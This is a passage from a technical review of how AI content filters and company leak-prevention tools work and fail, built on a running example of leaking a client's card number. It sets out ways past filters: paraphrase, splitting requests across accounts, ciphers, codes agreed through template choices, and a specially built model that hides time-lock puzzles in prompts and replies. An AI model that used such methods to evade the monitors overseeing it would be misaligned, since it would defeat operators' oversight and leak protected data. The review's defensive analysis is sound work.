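A monitor that follows one user's history depends on that user keeping the same account. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes effort and may itself look suspicious. They cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers split computer break-ins into plausible requests. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by banning the accounts involved. They also suggest services could make throwaway accounts harder to create by checking identities or payment details.

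*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works without user accounts by comparing each request with earlier requests from all users. It makes two embeddings of the request. One represents the literal meaning, and the other comes from a model trained to place parts of the same harmful plan close together. If the request nearly repeats an earlier one, the monitor repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second embedding is close to that of any earlier request.

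This monitor blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful plans, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10%. On average, the first block came between the second and third requests, so the user had usually already received one or two answers.

Storage limits how far back the comparison can go. Sun and colleagues could fit about six million past requests on one graphics card, which covers only 100 minutes at the 1,000 requests a second used in their storage test. A large service would need many more cards to catch pieces sent days apart.

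Anonymity remains a serious problem for such monitors. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that when a service can't tell which requests come from the same person, monitors either fail or block too many harmless requests. They also found that stronger identity checks make the service less private and harder to access.

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and one that remembers earlier requests has to keep more data. An employer can link one person's messages more easily than a public service can, because staff normally sign in under their own names. A monitor could therefore join the two halves of the Heron card number even if an employee sent them weeks apart, but it would have to store the digits from weeks of staff messages, and card numbers could also leak from that archive.

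## Paraphrase

A paraphrase keeps the content of a text but changes the words. For example, the employee might write, "The account named after the long-legged grey bird still pays by Visa, and every digit after the four is a one." This sentence passes the phrase, combination and card filters from the earlier examples, but a colleague would know which project the employee meant, and anyone who knows that Visa numbers usually have sixteen digits could work out the card number.

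Unlike base64, a paraphrase can't be decoded into a string that a filter can match, because many different texts could have led to it. The sentence about the bird might have come from the client note, an email or a conversation, and no fixed rule turns "long-legged grey bird" into "heron" rather than "crane". Even translation loses information. In Spanish the project might become "Proyecto Garza", but "garza" can mean a heron or an egret, so translating it back might give "Project Egret". Digits usually survive translation, so the card filter would still catch a card number in the Spanish version.

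A filter can try to detect reworded text by assessing its meaning or by looking for inexact matches with the protected text. Much of the research on inexact matching concerns filters that stop language models from copying their training data.

### Exact matching with a Bloom filter

Language models can repeat text memorised from their training data, which may infringe copyright or reveal personal data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter called MEMFREE to test how much protection exact matching gives when it works almost perfectly (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). Before the model adds a token to its reply, MEMFREE checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens (a 10-gram) from the training data. If it would, the model must use its next choice instead.

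Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token would take too long, so MEMFREE uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which runs occur in the data. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a run, a program converts it into several positions in the row, using a different hash function for each, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a run, the program looks at the bits in that run's positions. If any of them is 0, the run was never added. If all of them are 1, the run was probably added, although other runs may have set the same bits.

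A Bloom filter therefore never misses a run that it holds, but it has some false positives. For *N* runs and a false positive rate *p*, it needs

m = −N ln p / (ln 2)²

bits. At the 1% rate that Ippolito and colleagues used, this is about 9.6 bits per run, however long the runs are. Covering every run in their 800-gigabyte collection would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. They kept only runs that occurred at least ten times, because models mostly memorise repeated text, and this took 1.6 gigabytes.

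The MEMFREE filter reduced the number of test passages that a model with 6 billion parameters repeated word for word from more than 12,000 to four, all of them too rare to be in the filter. But the model often wrote a near copy instead, misspelling a word, changing the punctuation or replacing "and" with "&" before continuing with the original text. If a filter blocks only runs of ten copied tokens, a reply can change every tenth token and still reproduce up to 90% of a passage.

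Ippolito and colleagues counted near copies using BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many of a text's words and two-, three- and four-word runs also appear in a reference text. They read examples to choose a cut-off, and counted anything above 0.75 as a near copy. On this measure, models without MEMFREE had memorised up to twice as many passages as exact matching had found. BLEU can detect a copy with small changes but not a thorough paraphrase. The sentence about the grey bird shares no two-word run with the Heron record, so its BLEU score is 0.

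Ippolito and colleagues warned that blocking everything above the cut-off could cause many false positives. Exact matching already causes some. They found that in model answers for standard language tasks, 88.6% of the summaries of American bills contained at least one run that was in the filter, often part of a law's name. Some of these matches were coincidences, since about 1% of runs match by chance. In a set of Russian texts, 99.6% contained a match. The model's vocabulary was built for English and splits Russian words into many tokens, so a run of ten tokens covers only a few words.

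MEMFREE changes one token at a time instead of refusing the whole reply, so most false matches do little harm. But some changes affect the facts. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) gives an example where "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" became "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season". The same reply still contained several long pieces of the original article.

### GitHub Copilot's copying filter

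Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, has had a filter against copying since June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes it as an option to block suggestions that match at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks.

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter on a well-known function from the video game Quake. With the filter on, Copilot stopped before completing the function. When the variables had French names, the filter let Copilot complete it with French names throughout. A programmer would have recognised the function at once, but its characters no longer matched the original. Near copies also got through when the researchers gave Copilot unaltered code, because Copilot introduced small errors or changed capital letters.

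GitHub still compares stretches of about 150 characters, now against an index of its public repositories that it refreshes every few months. Depending on the customer's settings, Copilot discards a matching suggestion or shows it with a link to the original code and any licence. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match. Copilot does not check code that a programmer alters after accepting it.

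With the blocking option on, Copilot's coding agent, which carries out programming tasks on its own, doesn't block matches but highlights them in its session log, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). This is reasonable for open-source code, since a company that knows the source can comply with the licence or remove the code. It would not help with the Heron record, which might already have left the company by the time anyone read the log.

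OpenAI seems to have used a narrower filter. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) found signs that the filter blocked word-for-word copies of certain New York Times articles but did not block at least one other Times article.

### Newer filters and measures

Some newer systems rewrite copied text. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called BloomScrub. After the model finishes its reply, BloomScrub looks up every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter. It joins overlapping matches into longer quotations, so "abcd", "bcde" and "cdef" would become "abcdef". If any quotation is too long, a language model rewrites the reply, and the check starts again. If long quotations remain after a set number of attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

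BloomScrub removed almost all quotations of more than 100 characters from the replies of a model trained to memorise news articles. Around 20% of the model's unfiltered replies had contained such quotations. Between 5.6% and 10.9% of replies, depending on the collection of articles, still had a quotation of more than 50 characters, often because it included a long name. One church in the articles has a 62-character name, which no rewriting could shorten without losing information. With refusals switched on, no quotations of more than 50 characters remained.

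BloomScrub rewrites a reply to give the same information in different words. This can help with copyright, which protects an author's expression but generally not the facts. It doesn't help with confidentiality, because a perfect rewrite of the Heron record would still reveal the project and the card number. Zhang and colleagues claim a guarantee only for word-for-word quotations and leave non-literal copying as an open problem.

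*Anchored Decoding* (2026) compares the main model's predictions at every token with those of a model that hasn't memorised the text. If the predictions differ sharply, the main model is probably reciting it. In tests with Llama 3.1 70B, this difference was a reliable sign of memorised text, and the risk of copying was highest near the start of a reply. The method probably wouldn't detect a leak of the Heron record, because the record comes from the employee's prompt, which both models receive, so both could easily repeat it.

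Measures of near-copying have also changed. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare a reply with a whole book. They find all the passages that match word for word, join any that are at most two words apart, and drop those with fewer than 20 matching words. They then join passages up to ten words apart and drop any with fewer than 100 matching words. Finally, they calculate the share of the book's words that the remaining passages contain.

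A text with one changed token in every ten would pass MEMFREE, but the measure used by Ahmed and colleagues would join the pieces and count them. A thorough paraphrase scores zero on this measure, as does any text as short as the Heron record. Ahmed and colleagues set strict limits because they wanted evidence of memorisation that nobody could explain as coincidence, accepting that they would miss some copying. Even with these limits, they found long near copies of books in the output of all four commercial models they tested in 2025, despite the companies' safeguards. In most of their experiments, the near copies covered 10% of the book or less.

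### How classifiers handle rewording

Classifier filters do better on paraphrases than string filters, but rewording still causes many misses. In the JRC study, the 15 models missed between 3% and 51% of unsafe prompts reworded with euphemisms, metaphors or vague language. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32%. Bassani and Sanchez reworded the prompts by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

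The four Granite Guardian models did best, missing 3% to 9%, while each of the others missed at least 21%. The test included no euphemistic versions of the safe prompts, so it can't show whether Granite Guardian detected the meaning of the euphemisms or blocked unusual wording in general. The second explanation is plausible, because these models also blocked many safe prompts with misspelled or disguised keywords.

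In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models on reworded answers instead of prompts. A small language model rewrote each answer several times and discarded versions that it judged to have a different meaning. Pinneri and Louizos then counted how often at least one remaining version changed the guard's verdict. They grouped the answers by the guard's original score and called those between 0.25 and 0.75 "unclear".

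| Guard model | Clearly unsafe | Unclear | Clearly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Rewording often made a guard pass an answer it had confidently blocked, but rarely did the reverse. For an operator, that means more false negatives and few extra false positives. The rates in the "clearly unsafe" column are probably imprecise, since round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few answers fell into this group. They also depend on the number of rewordings, because a single changed verdict counts. Some rewordings may have altered the meaning slightly despite the check.

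Further training made the guards more consistent. Pinneri and Louizos calculated one target score for each set of rewordings and trained the guard to score every version close to it. With the average as the target, the guards changed their verdicts less often, partly because they had started to rate almost everything as safe. A more cautious target avoided this. Averaged over the three groups, Llama Guard 3 8B's rate of changed verdicts fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on a separate safety test rose by about two percentage points.

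The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the guards hadn't seen in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 58% to 37% on clearly unsafe answers but rose from 6.5% to 10% on clearly safe ones. The retrained guard therefore blocked more harmless text in these styles.

The highest miss rates come from an automated test in *Open, Closed and Broken*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A program produced 100 variants of each of four questions about building weapons. An open-source content filter, not named in the report, classified 97 to 99 of the 100 variants of each question as harmless.

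These rates are hard to interpret. Unit 42 doesn't report how the filter handled the original questions, so the filter may have missed those too. The program added and removed words at random, so some variants may no longer have asked for anything harmful, and the filter would have been right to pass them. When Unit 42 gave the variants to three models that write answers, it counted a success only if the answer contained information about the weapon's ingredients. One model gave such information for 1% to 4% of the variants, depending on the question. The other two did so for 5% to 90%, so the result for one question is a poor guide to the result for another. Unit 42's parent company sells a product that filters prompts.

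The evidence on translation is less direct. Three of the five Chinese chat services described earlier blocked largely different questions in English and in Chinese, as word-list filters would. A guard model trained in several languages should do better. An employer could translate every message into English before checking it, but the check would then work only if the translation used "heron" and not "egret".

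People also have difficulty recognizing paraphrases. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on paraphrased plagiarism, in which human judges were right 78% of the time on average and a trained detector 73%. Employers therefore can't assume that a human reviewer will correct all of a filter's mistakes.

### Where the protected content ends

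Even a filter that understood every sentence perfectly would need a rule for how much a text may reveal. "One of our clients pays by card" summarizes the Heron record but reveals almost nothing, while the sentence about the grey bird reveals nearly everything. Many possible hints fall between these two. For hints about the card number, the table shows how many sixteen-digit numbers with a valid check digit fit each one.

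| Clue | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|
| It is a Visa card | 100 trillion |
| It is a Visa card ending in 1111 | 10 billion |
| It starts with 411111 and ends in 1111 | 100,000 |
| All the digits except one are ones | 16 |
| It is a Visa card, and all the digits except one are ones | 1 |

The last clue gives the whole number without containing a digit. Visa numbers start with 4, so the exception must be the first digit, 4. A card filter would let this clue through and might block a harmless test number. Shops print details like the second clue on receipts, and an employer would probably allow it.

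An employer could block any message that leaves fewer than 1,000 possible card numbers. To apply this rule, a filter would have to work out what each sentence implies and take into account what the recipient has already learned. "It is a Visa card" is harmless on its own, but it reveals the full number to someone who already knows that all but one of the digits are 1.

Leaks of the project name can't be counted when it is paraphrased, because whether a phrase is a leak depends on who reads it. "The bird account" identifies the project to a colleague but not to a stranger. A refusal can also hint at a secret. If a company's chat assistant answers questions about every client except one, users may infer that something about that client is secret.

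Courts have faced a similar problem in copyright cases for about a century. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai et al., 2024) quotes *Nichols v. Universal*, a 1930 American case in which the court held that copyright can't cover only the exact text, because a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. But the court also observed that "a great number of patterns of increasing generality" fit any work as more detail is left out. The law sets no fixed boundary between a detailed retelling of a novel, which may infringe copyright, and the novel's general idea, which anyone may use.

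To detect copied plots automatically, researchers have to choose a cutoff. Chen and colleagues asked models to write original stories and counted a story as a copy of a novel's plot if it shared more than five of about 20 key events. By this rule, Llama 3 70B copied the plot in 6.9% of its stories and the 8B version in 2.3%. The smaller model hardly ever copied text word for word (0.2% of tests), so a filter for exact copies would have caught little. MEMFREE reduced word-for-word copying but not the copying of events and characters. The event counts are approximate because the program's results often differed from human readers' judgments.

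A threshold on similarity of meaning works in much the same way. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings of passages from unrelated books. Their similarity averaged about 0.33, where identical texts score 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. The paper set the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average, at about 0.625, which would flag one unrelated pair in 1,000 if the scores followed a normal distribution. In the paper's own data, the rate was up to four times as high.

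Suppose an employer compared a million harmless messages with the Heron record, and the scores were distributed like those of the unrelated books. A threshold of 0.625 would cause about 1,000 false alerts. The employer could lower the threshold to 0.5 to catch vaguer hints, but that would cause about 37,000. Protecting more records would also add false alerts. With 100 records and a threshold of 0.625, about 9.5% of harmless messages would match at least one record by chance (1 − 0.999^100), assuming the comparisons are independent.

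Alshehyari and colleagues also tried to separate permitted questions from forbidden ones. A model trained to memorise five old novels was supposed to answer "Who is Jonathan Harker and what is his role in the story?" but not describe Harker's first meeting with Count Dracula. Both requests concern Harker, and a good answer to the permitted question might well mention the meeting. A classifier using the model's activations caught 87% of the forbidden requests and flagged 11.3% of the permitted inputs.

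As a filter, this classifier refused 84% of the forbidden plot questions, and only one of 200 replies was similar enough to the book to count as a leak. Human judges also saw less risk of copying, but mainly because the system refused so often. Retraining the model instead nearly eliminated word-for-word copying, but 58% of its answers to permitted questions were then repetitive or incoherent. The researchers consider blocking paraphrased content without blocking legitimate answers an unsolved problem.

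An employer can at least set different limits for different parts of a record. Few employees need to describe a card number in a chat, so a strict rule against hints about card numbers would interrupt little legitimate work. But employees on Project Heron have to write about it every day, and a filter strict enough to catch every allusion to the project would block many of their ordinary requests.

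## Arguments that filtering cannot be complete

A better filter might catch any one of the disguises described so far, such as a cipher or a euphemism. But several groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can catch all of them. How much this matters in practice depends on how closely real models, users and filters match those assumptions.

### Judging a program by what it does

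Glukhov and colleagues start with programs, because language models write code and an operator may want to block harmful code. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. An example is sending the Heron card number to an outside address.

No filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it will leak a card number. For any program A, one can write a program B that runs A with its network access switched off and sends the card number only once A finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether A finishes by checking whether B leaks the number. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program.

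This argument holds only if programs can be any length and run for any length of time. Real models have a maximum output length, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem then doesn't strictly apply. A maximum length leaves only finitely many possible outputs, so a table with the right verdict for each would be a perfect filter. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) adds that no single procedure can produce the right table for every maximum length. A filter can also make a narrower check, such as running a program for a million steps to see whether it leaks the number in that time.

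Amer and colleagues also proved more generally that, for a model that could write any text of any length, a perfect filter exists if and only if some procedure can decide whether a text breaks the rule. Deciding is easy when the rule is a list of banned phrases. When no such procedure exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. But this result sets no minimum error rate, because the model might almost never write any of the misjudged texts.

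Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach similar conclusions about AI agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. For any program meant to predict whether agents are dangerous, they construct an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction. Limits on memory and running time make prediction possible in principle, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take impractically long on large cases.

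### Any text could be a code

Glukhov and colleagues proved another theorem that does hold for outputs of limited length. It has three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, so is any encoded version that the recipient can decode.
2. The model can apply any reversible transformation to its output if the user asks for it.
3. The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

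It follows that the operator must permit either every output or none.

The proof is easiest to follow with a model that can write only four texts: "Heron", "Egret", "yes" and "no". The employer forbids "Heron" and permits the rest. A user could ask the model to swap "Heron" with any one of the other three.

| What the model would have written | Swap with "yes" | Swap with "no" | Swap with "Egret" |
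|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | yes | no | Egret |
| Egret | Egret | Egret | Heron |
| yes | Heron | yes | yes |
| no | no | Heron | no |

Every swap is reversible because each text appears exactly once in each column. If the model writes "yes", the filter can't distinguish a plain answer from "Heron" after the first swap. Since the user may know about the swap, the filter has to block "yes". The other two swaps rule out "no" and "Egret" in the same way, so the filter has to block every text unless the employer permits "Heron" as well. The same argument works for any number of texts, because some transformation swaps any forbidden text with any permitted one.

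The proof treats the mere possibility of a code as a violation, but in practice "yes" is far more likely to be a plain answer than a disguised project name. The theorem rules out a filter that is certain to be right, but not one that is right nearly all the time.

### How well the premises hold

Real models make mistakes when they apply complicated transformations, and their answers can also get worse, as the tests on scattered questions showed. Models that can run code avoid much of this difficulty, as they did in the tests with invisible characters.

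A more serious limitation is that the user must already know the secret. To ask for a swap between "Heron" and "yes", a user must know the word "Heron", so an outsider trying to discover the project's name couldn't make the request. A mapping from one harmless sentence to one particular secret has to contain the secret. For example, instructions that link "The weather is fine" to the Heron card number must contain about 50 bits of information, as much as the number itself.

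As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the user therefore needs a transformation that works on any content, such as ROT13, to learn something new. Such a transformation seldom produces a natural sentence. Even if a filter cannot decode ROT13, it could flag a word like "Ureba" as strange. Some general rules do produce ordinary words, such as replacing each digit with an agreed word. The card number would then become a list of sixteen words, and a filter might or might not flag the list as having no purpose.

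An output filter that also reads the request could catch the user asking for the transformation. The theorem doesn't cover such filters, but Glukhov and colleagues describe a possible way to evade them. In a key exchange, two parties agree on a secret key by sending messages that anyone may read, without revealing the key to an eavesdropper. A user and a model with a code tool could in principle do this and then encrypt the reply. The filter couldn't read the reply, but it could block anything that looks random. The scheme would also fail if the filter could read the model's calculations, which would include the model's secret part of the exchange.

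The first premise defines forbidden content by what the recipient can decode. An employer could instead forbid particular texts, and Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect filter then exists for outputs of limited length. In the four-text model, a one-line program can block "Heron" and nothing else, but a user who had asked for the first swap would still read "yes" as "Heron". The two results are compatible because they concern different rules, and the employer cares about what the recipient can decode.

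### Puzzles that take time to open

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some harmful prompts can get past any filter much weaker than the model. Unlike the argument about codes, the proof doesn't need the user and the model to share a secret. It uses time-lock puzzles, which three cryptographers proposed in 1996. The sender can create such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else must compute for a long time to open it, and adding more computers doesn't help.

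The original design uses repeated squaring. The sender chooses two secret prime numbers, say 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77. The puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Each squaring starts from the previous result, so ten people working together would be no faster than one.

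The sender has a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Anyone who knows the two primes can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and many more squarings. Nobody has proved that the shortcut requires the primes, but decades of experience support the assumption. Quantum computers could break this design, so cryptographers have also built puzzles on a problem they expect to resist quantum attacks.

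Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the solution of a puzzle as the key, and hide both the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. To write the prompt, they use a program that imitates an ordinary user. Like a language model, the program chooses its words partly by using random numbers. They replace those numbers with a suitably scrambled version of the puzzle and the encrypted request, and the program still writes an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a poem.

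A specially built model can recover the numbers from the words, open the puzzle and answer the hidden request. A single word may not identify the random bits used to choose it. Suppose the program should choose one word a quarter of the time and another word otherwise. It can draw two random bits and choose the first word only if both are 0. The second word then fits the other three possible draws, so it doesn't reveal which one occurred. The method carries this uncertainty into the choice of the next words, which eventually resolve it.

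The theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no input filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The puzzle in a harmful prompt looks like random numbers to such a filter. The model almost always behaves like the ordinary model inside it when given innocent prompts, so routine testing probably wouldn't expose it.

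"Much faster" here means that if the model takes about *t* steps to produce a token, the filter takes fewer than about *t*^ε steps, where ε is some number below 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took fewer than about a million. In the conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) note that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters and that leading commercial models are much larger. But the theorem doesn't determine whether a hundredfold gap, for example, is enough.

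Even filters more powerful than the model fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key. This version of the theorem requires a weaker cryptographic assumption, but also a model that cooperates with the attacker.

A filter could also rewrite each prompt to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues proved that this can fail too, if a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies a model's text) could survive the same edits. No known watermark survives every kind of edit, so the result leaves open how well thorough rewriting would work.

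### Harm that appears only later

Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters applies even when the filter is no weaker than the model. For any model, they construct another that hides time-lock puzzles in its replies, which take far longer to open than either the model or the filter can run. They define a reply's harm by the contents of its puzzle once opened. By this measure the replies are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's.

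The puzzle represents any harm that is hard to foresee. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. A filter might recognise the harm only by working through consequences that take months to unfold. Ball and colleagues conclude that the only way to judge some outputs is to carry them out.

The harm is much easier to define for the Heron record, since a reply either reveals the card number or doesn't. The construction still matters because a model could lock the number in a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary reply. Unlike in the key exchange, the reply wouldn't look random. A recipient who could work out the model's random choices might spend a week solving the puzzle, while an output filter has to decide within seconds. Nobody has shown that an ordinary model would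 hide data this way unless someone built it to.

### From constructed models to real ones

The strongest objection to both theorems is that the model they describe exists only for the proof. Greg Gluch, a coauthor of the paper, taught the input theorem in an MIT course in April 2026. The students' notes, Marinov and Fitzgerald's *Lecture 18* (2026), stress that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to attack, because the harmful model is a new program wrapped around the original. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the proof when it concludes that there will always be a way through any filter.

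Ball and colleagues reply that an outside regulator may have to filter a model without knowing how it works. A claim that a method makes every model safe is false if the method fails for one model. This is a good answer to anyone who makes that claim, but it doesn't help a company estimate the risk from the particular model it uses.

They also argue that, in cryptography, weaknesses that look contrived have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Experts had regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity until 2016, when attackers used it to steal over $60 million on the Ethereum network. The example is a good reason not to dismiss theoretical weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often they lead to attacks, since weaknesses that are never exploited get little attention.

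*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) provides more direct evidence, reporting that disguised requests succeeded against unmodified commercial models. The disguise was a simple cipher, and Jaiden Fairoze, the lead author, told Quanta Magazine that the work used no cryptography. The attack confirms that it is dangerous when a model can decode text that its filter can't. But a filter that decoded the cipher would close this gap, whereas a fast filter couldn't open a time-lock puzzle. The evidence may not concern separate filters, because Ball and colleagues describe the defences that failed as built into the models.

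The theorem is also limited to filters that can't look inside the model, so it doesn't cover probes that read the model's internal activity, though these aren't guaranteed to work either. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. The proof supports only part of this, because it shows that filters with far fewer resources than the model can fail, but not that filters with equal resources would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald leave open whether a filter as powerful as the model could work, and point out that its developers would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

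### Reducing risk without a guarantee

Together, the theorems rule out a general guarantee that a filter will stop all forbidden content and pass everything else, but they don't show that filters are useless. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy set an acceptable error rate and state which uses and attackers it applies to, instead of demanding that a system never produce certain content.

Attackers matter because a low average error rate can hide a large expected loss. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of those requests get past the filter, and each success costs the company at least $1 million. The expected loss is then at least 0.0001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $50 per request, even if the filter makes no mistakes on any other request. A better filter that cut the attackers' success rate to 1% would lower that minimum to $1, so it would be worth a lot of money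 even though neither filter offers a guarantee.

### Allowing only approved outputs

An operator who needs more certainty can list what the model may send and block everything else. Glukhov and colleagues call the entries prompt templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date] about [Topic]" for an email assistant. A language model chooses the template that fits best, and other software fills in the blanks. Because the list is finite, people can check every template before the service launches.

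A cipher is of little use against such a list, because an encoded secret would have to match an approved template exactly, which is extremely unlikely. But the blanks in the templates need separate rules. If "[Topic]" accepts any text, it can hold the Heron card number, so the employer would have to restrict it to approved topics or keep its contents away from anyone who shouldn't see them.

The choice of template can also carry information. With 1,000 approved templates, a sequence of five replies has 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ possibilities, enough to encode the card number's fifteen free digits. A user who persuaded the model to choose its replies by an agreed code could therefore get the whole number in five messages. A model that could answer only "yes" or "no" could reveal it in 50 answers. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that in the worst case, an output filter is completely safe only if it permits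 a single reply.

The operator can prevent this by also restricting requests to templates. If each request always gets the same reply, a lookup table can replace the model, and users cannot instruct a lookup table to use a code. The operator could even check which replies would be harmful in combination, but a table with 1,000 entries already allows 10¹⁵ sequences of five.

For agents, the list has to cover complete actions rather than tools alone. Franco and Gershenson show that a list of approved tools gives little protection if one of them is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agent can then pass any forbidden program to the interpreter as data while calling only approved tools.

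Restricting a language model to a list of approved outputs removes most of what makes it useful. Amer and colleagues show that for any rule and any pattern of use, some finite list permits nothing forbidden and blocks acceptable outputs as rarely as the operator likes. Such a list might be short for a help desk that answers the same 200 questions every day, but it would be impossibly long for an assistant that summarises client notes, because nearly every summary is new. Missing replies can also affect safety, since the assistant couldn't warn a client that a card may have been stolen if nobody had written a template for that warning.

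## Content inspection in company leak prevention

If a company's staff write to clients all day, it can't limit them to approved sentences, but it can inspect what they send. Data loss prevention (DLP) covers the tools and rules an organisation uses to stop confidential data from leaving. Content inspection is the part of DLP that reads the data itself to decide whether it may leave.

DLP has an advantage over filters against weapons content because the company holds the texts it wants to protect. It has the client note and the Heron card number on file and can compare outgoing messages with them, whereas nobody can list every dangerous sentence about chemistry for a weapons filter to match.

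### Where the inspection takes place

DLP tools look for confidential data in three places. They scan stored files, and might find the Heron note in a folder that the whole company can open. They monitor data in use on an employee's computer, such as when someone prints a file or pastes text into a browser. They also check data in transit, such as emails and uploads leaving the company's network.

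Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a tool on the network can read it only if the company has set up its computers to let the tool decrypt it. A program on the employee's computer can check the text before the browser encrypts it. On Windows computers, Microsoft's data loss prevention software can stop an employee from pasting a card number into ChatGPT, or show a warning that the employee can override.

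Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes how a network tool inspects prompts and replies. AI services often send prompts in undocumented formats, so the tool first identifies the service and the action, such as sending a prompt to ChatGPT, and then extracts the prompt from the rest of the request. The reply arrives in pieces of a few words each, which the tool joins before checking.

### Nearby keywords and exact records

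The earlier card filter flagged "Parcel 9205 5000 0000 0003 is late" because the parcel number happens to have a valid check digit. A DLP rule can avoid many of these false positives by also requiring a keyword nearby. If the employer required "card" or "Visa" within 50 characters of the digits, the rule would allow the parcel number and still catch the Heron record. But it would miss "Heron pays with 4111 1111 1111 1111", which contains neither keyword.

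In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the same method to remove birth dates from text before it reaches a language model. Their pattern removes a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so the years of employment in a résumé stay in place.

Exact record matching compares a message with the company's own data. The company takes the card numbers from its client database, removes the spaces and computes a hash of each one, which is a fixed-length code that is hard to reverse. The DLP service receives only the hashes. When a message contains sixteen digits, the service hashes them in the same way and checks whether the result matches any of the company's hashes. It would find a match for the Heron number but not for the parcel number.

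Changing a single digit of a card number completely changes its hash, so hash matching misses a number whose last digit has been raised by one. The tool also has to find the digits before it can hash them. If its pattern doesn't allow full stops between groups of digits, it never looks up "4111.1111.1111.1111".

Exact matching can still produce false positives, such as when a developer pastes the Heron number as a test value. The employer could make the rule require a second item from the same database row, such as the client's name, but the rule would then miss a leak of the number alone.

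Hashing also gives the table only limited protection, because card numbers are short. There are about 100 trillion valid sixteen-digit Visa numbers, and a computer that hashed a billion a second could try them all in 28 hours. So the company has to guard the table or include a secret key in the hash calculation.

### Document fingerprints

A client note has no fixed format and may not match any database entry. To detect copies, a DLP tool can split the note into short, overlapping sequences of words or characters and store their hashes as a fingerprint. It then splits and hashes each outgoing message in the same way and counts the matching hashes.

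Suppose the note consists of this sentence:

"Project Heron will move its payments to a new card in March because the old supplier raised its fees twice last year."

It has 22 words and therefore 20 three-word sequences, starting with "Project Heron will", "Heron will move" and "will move its". An employee might copy only the first 12 words, up to "March". Another might change every fifth word:

"Project Heron will move all payments to a new Visa in March because the previous supplier raised its fees repeatedly last year."

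A third might reword the whole note:

"From March, the wading-bird account pays by a different Visa, since its former provider put prices up two times in the past year."

The table shows how many of the original sequences survive. It also gives the results for five-word sequences, of which the note has 18.

| Text in the message | Three-word sequences | Five-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
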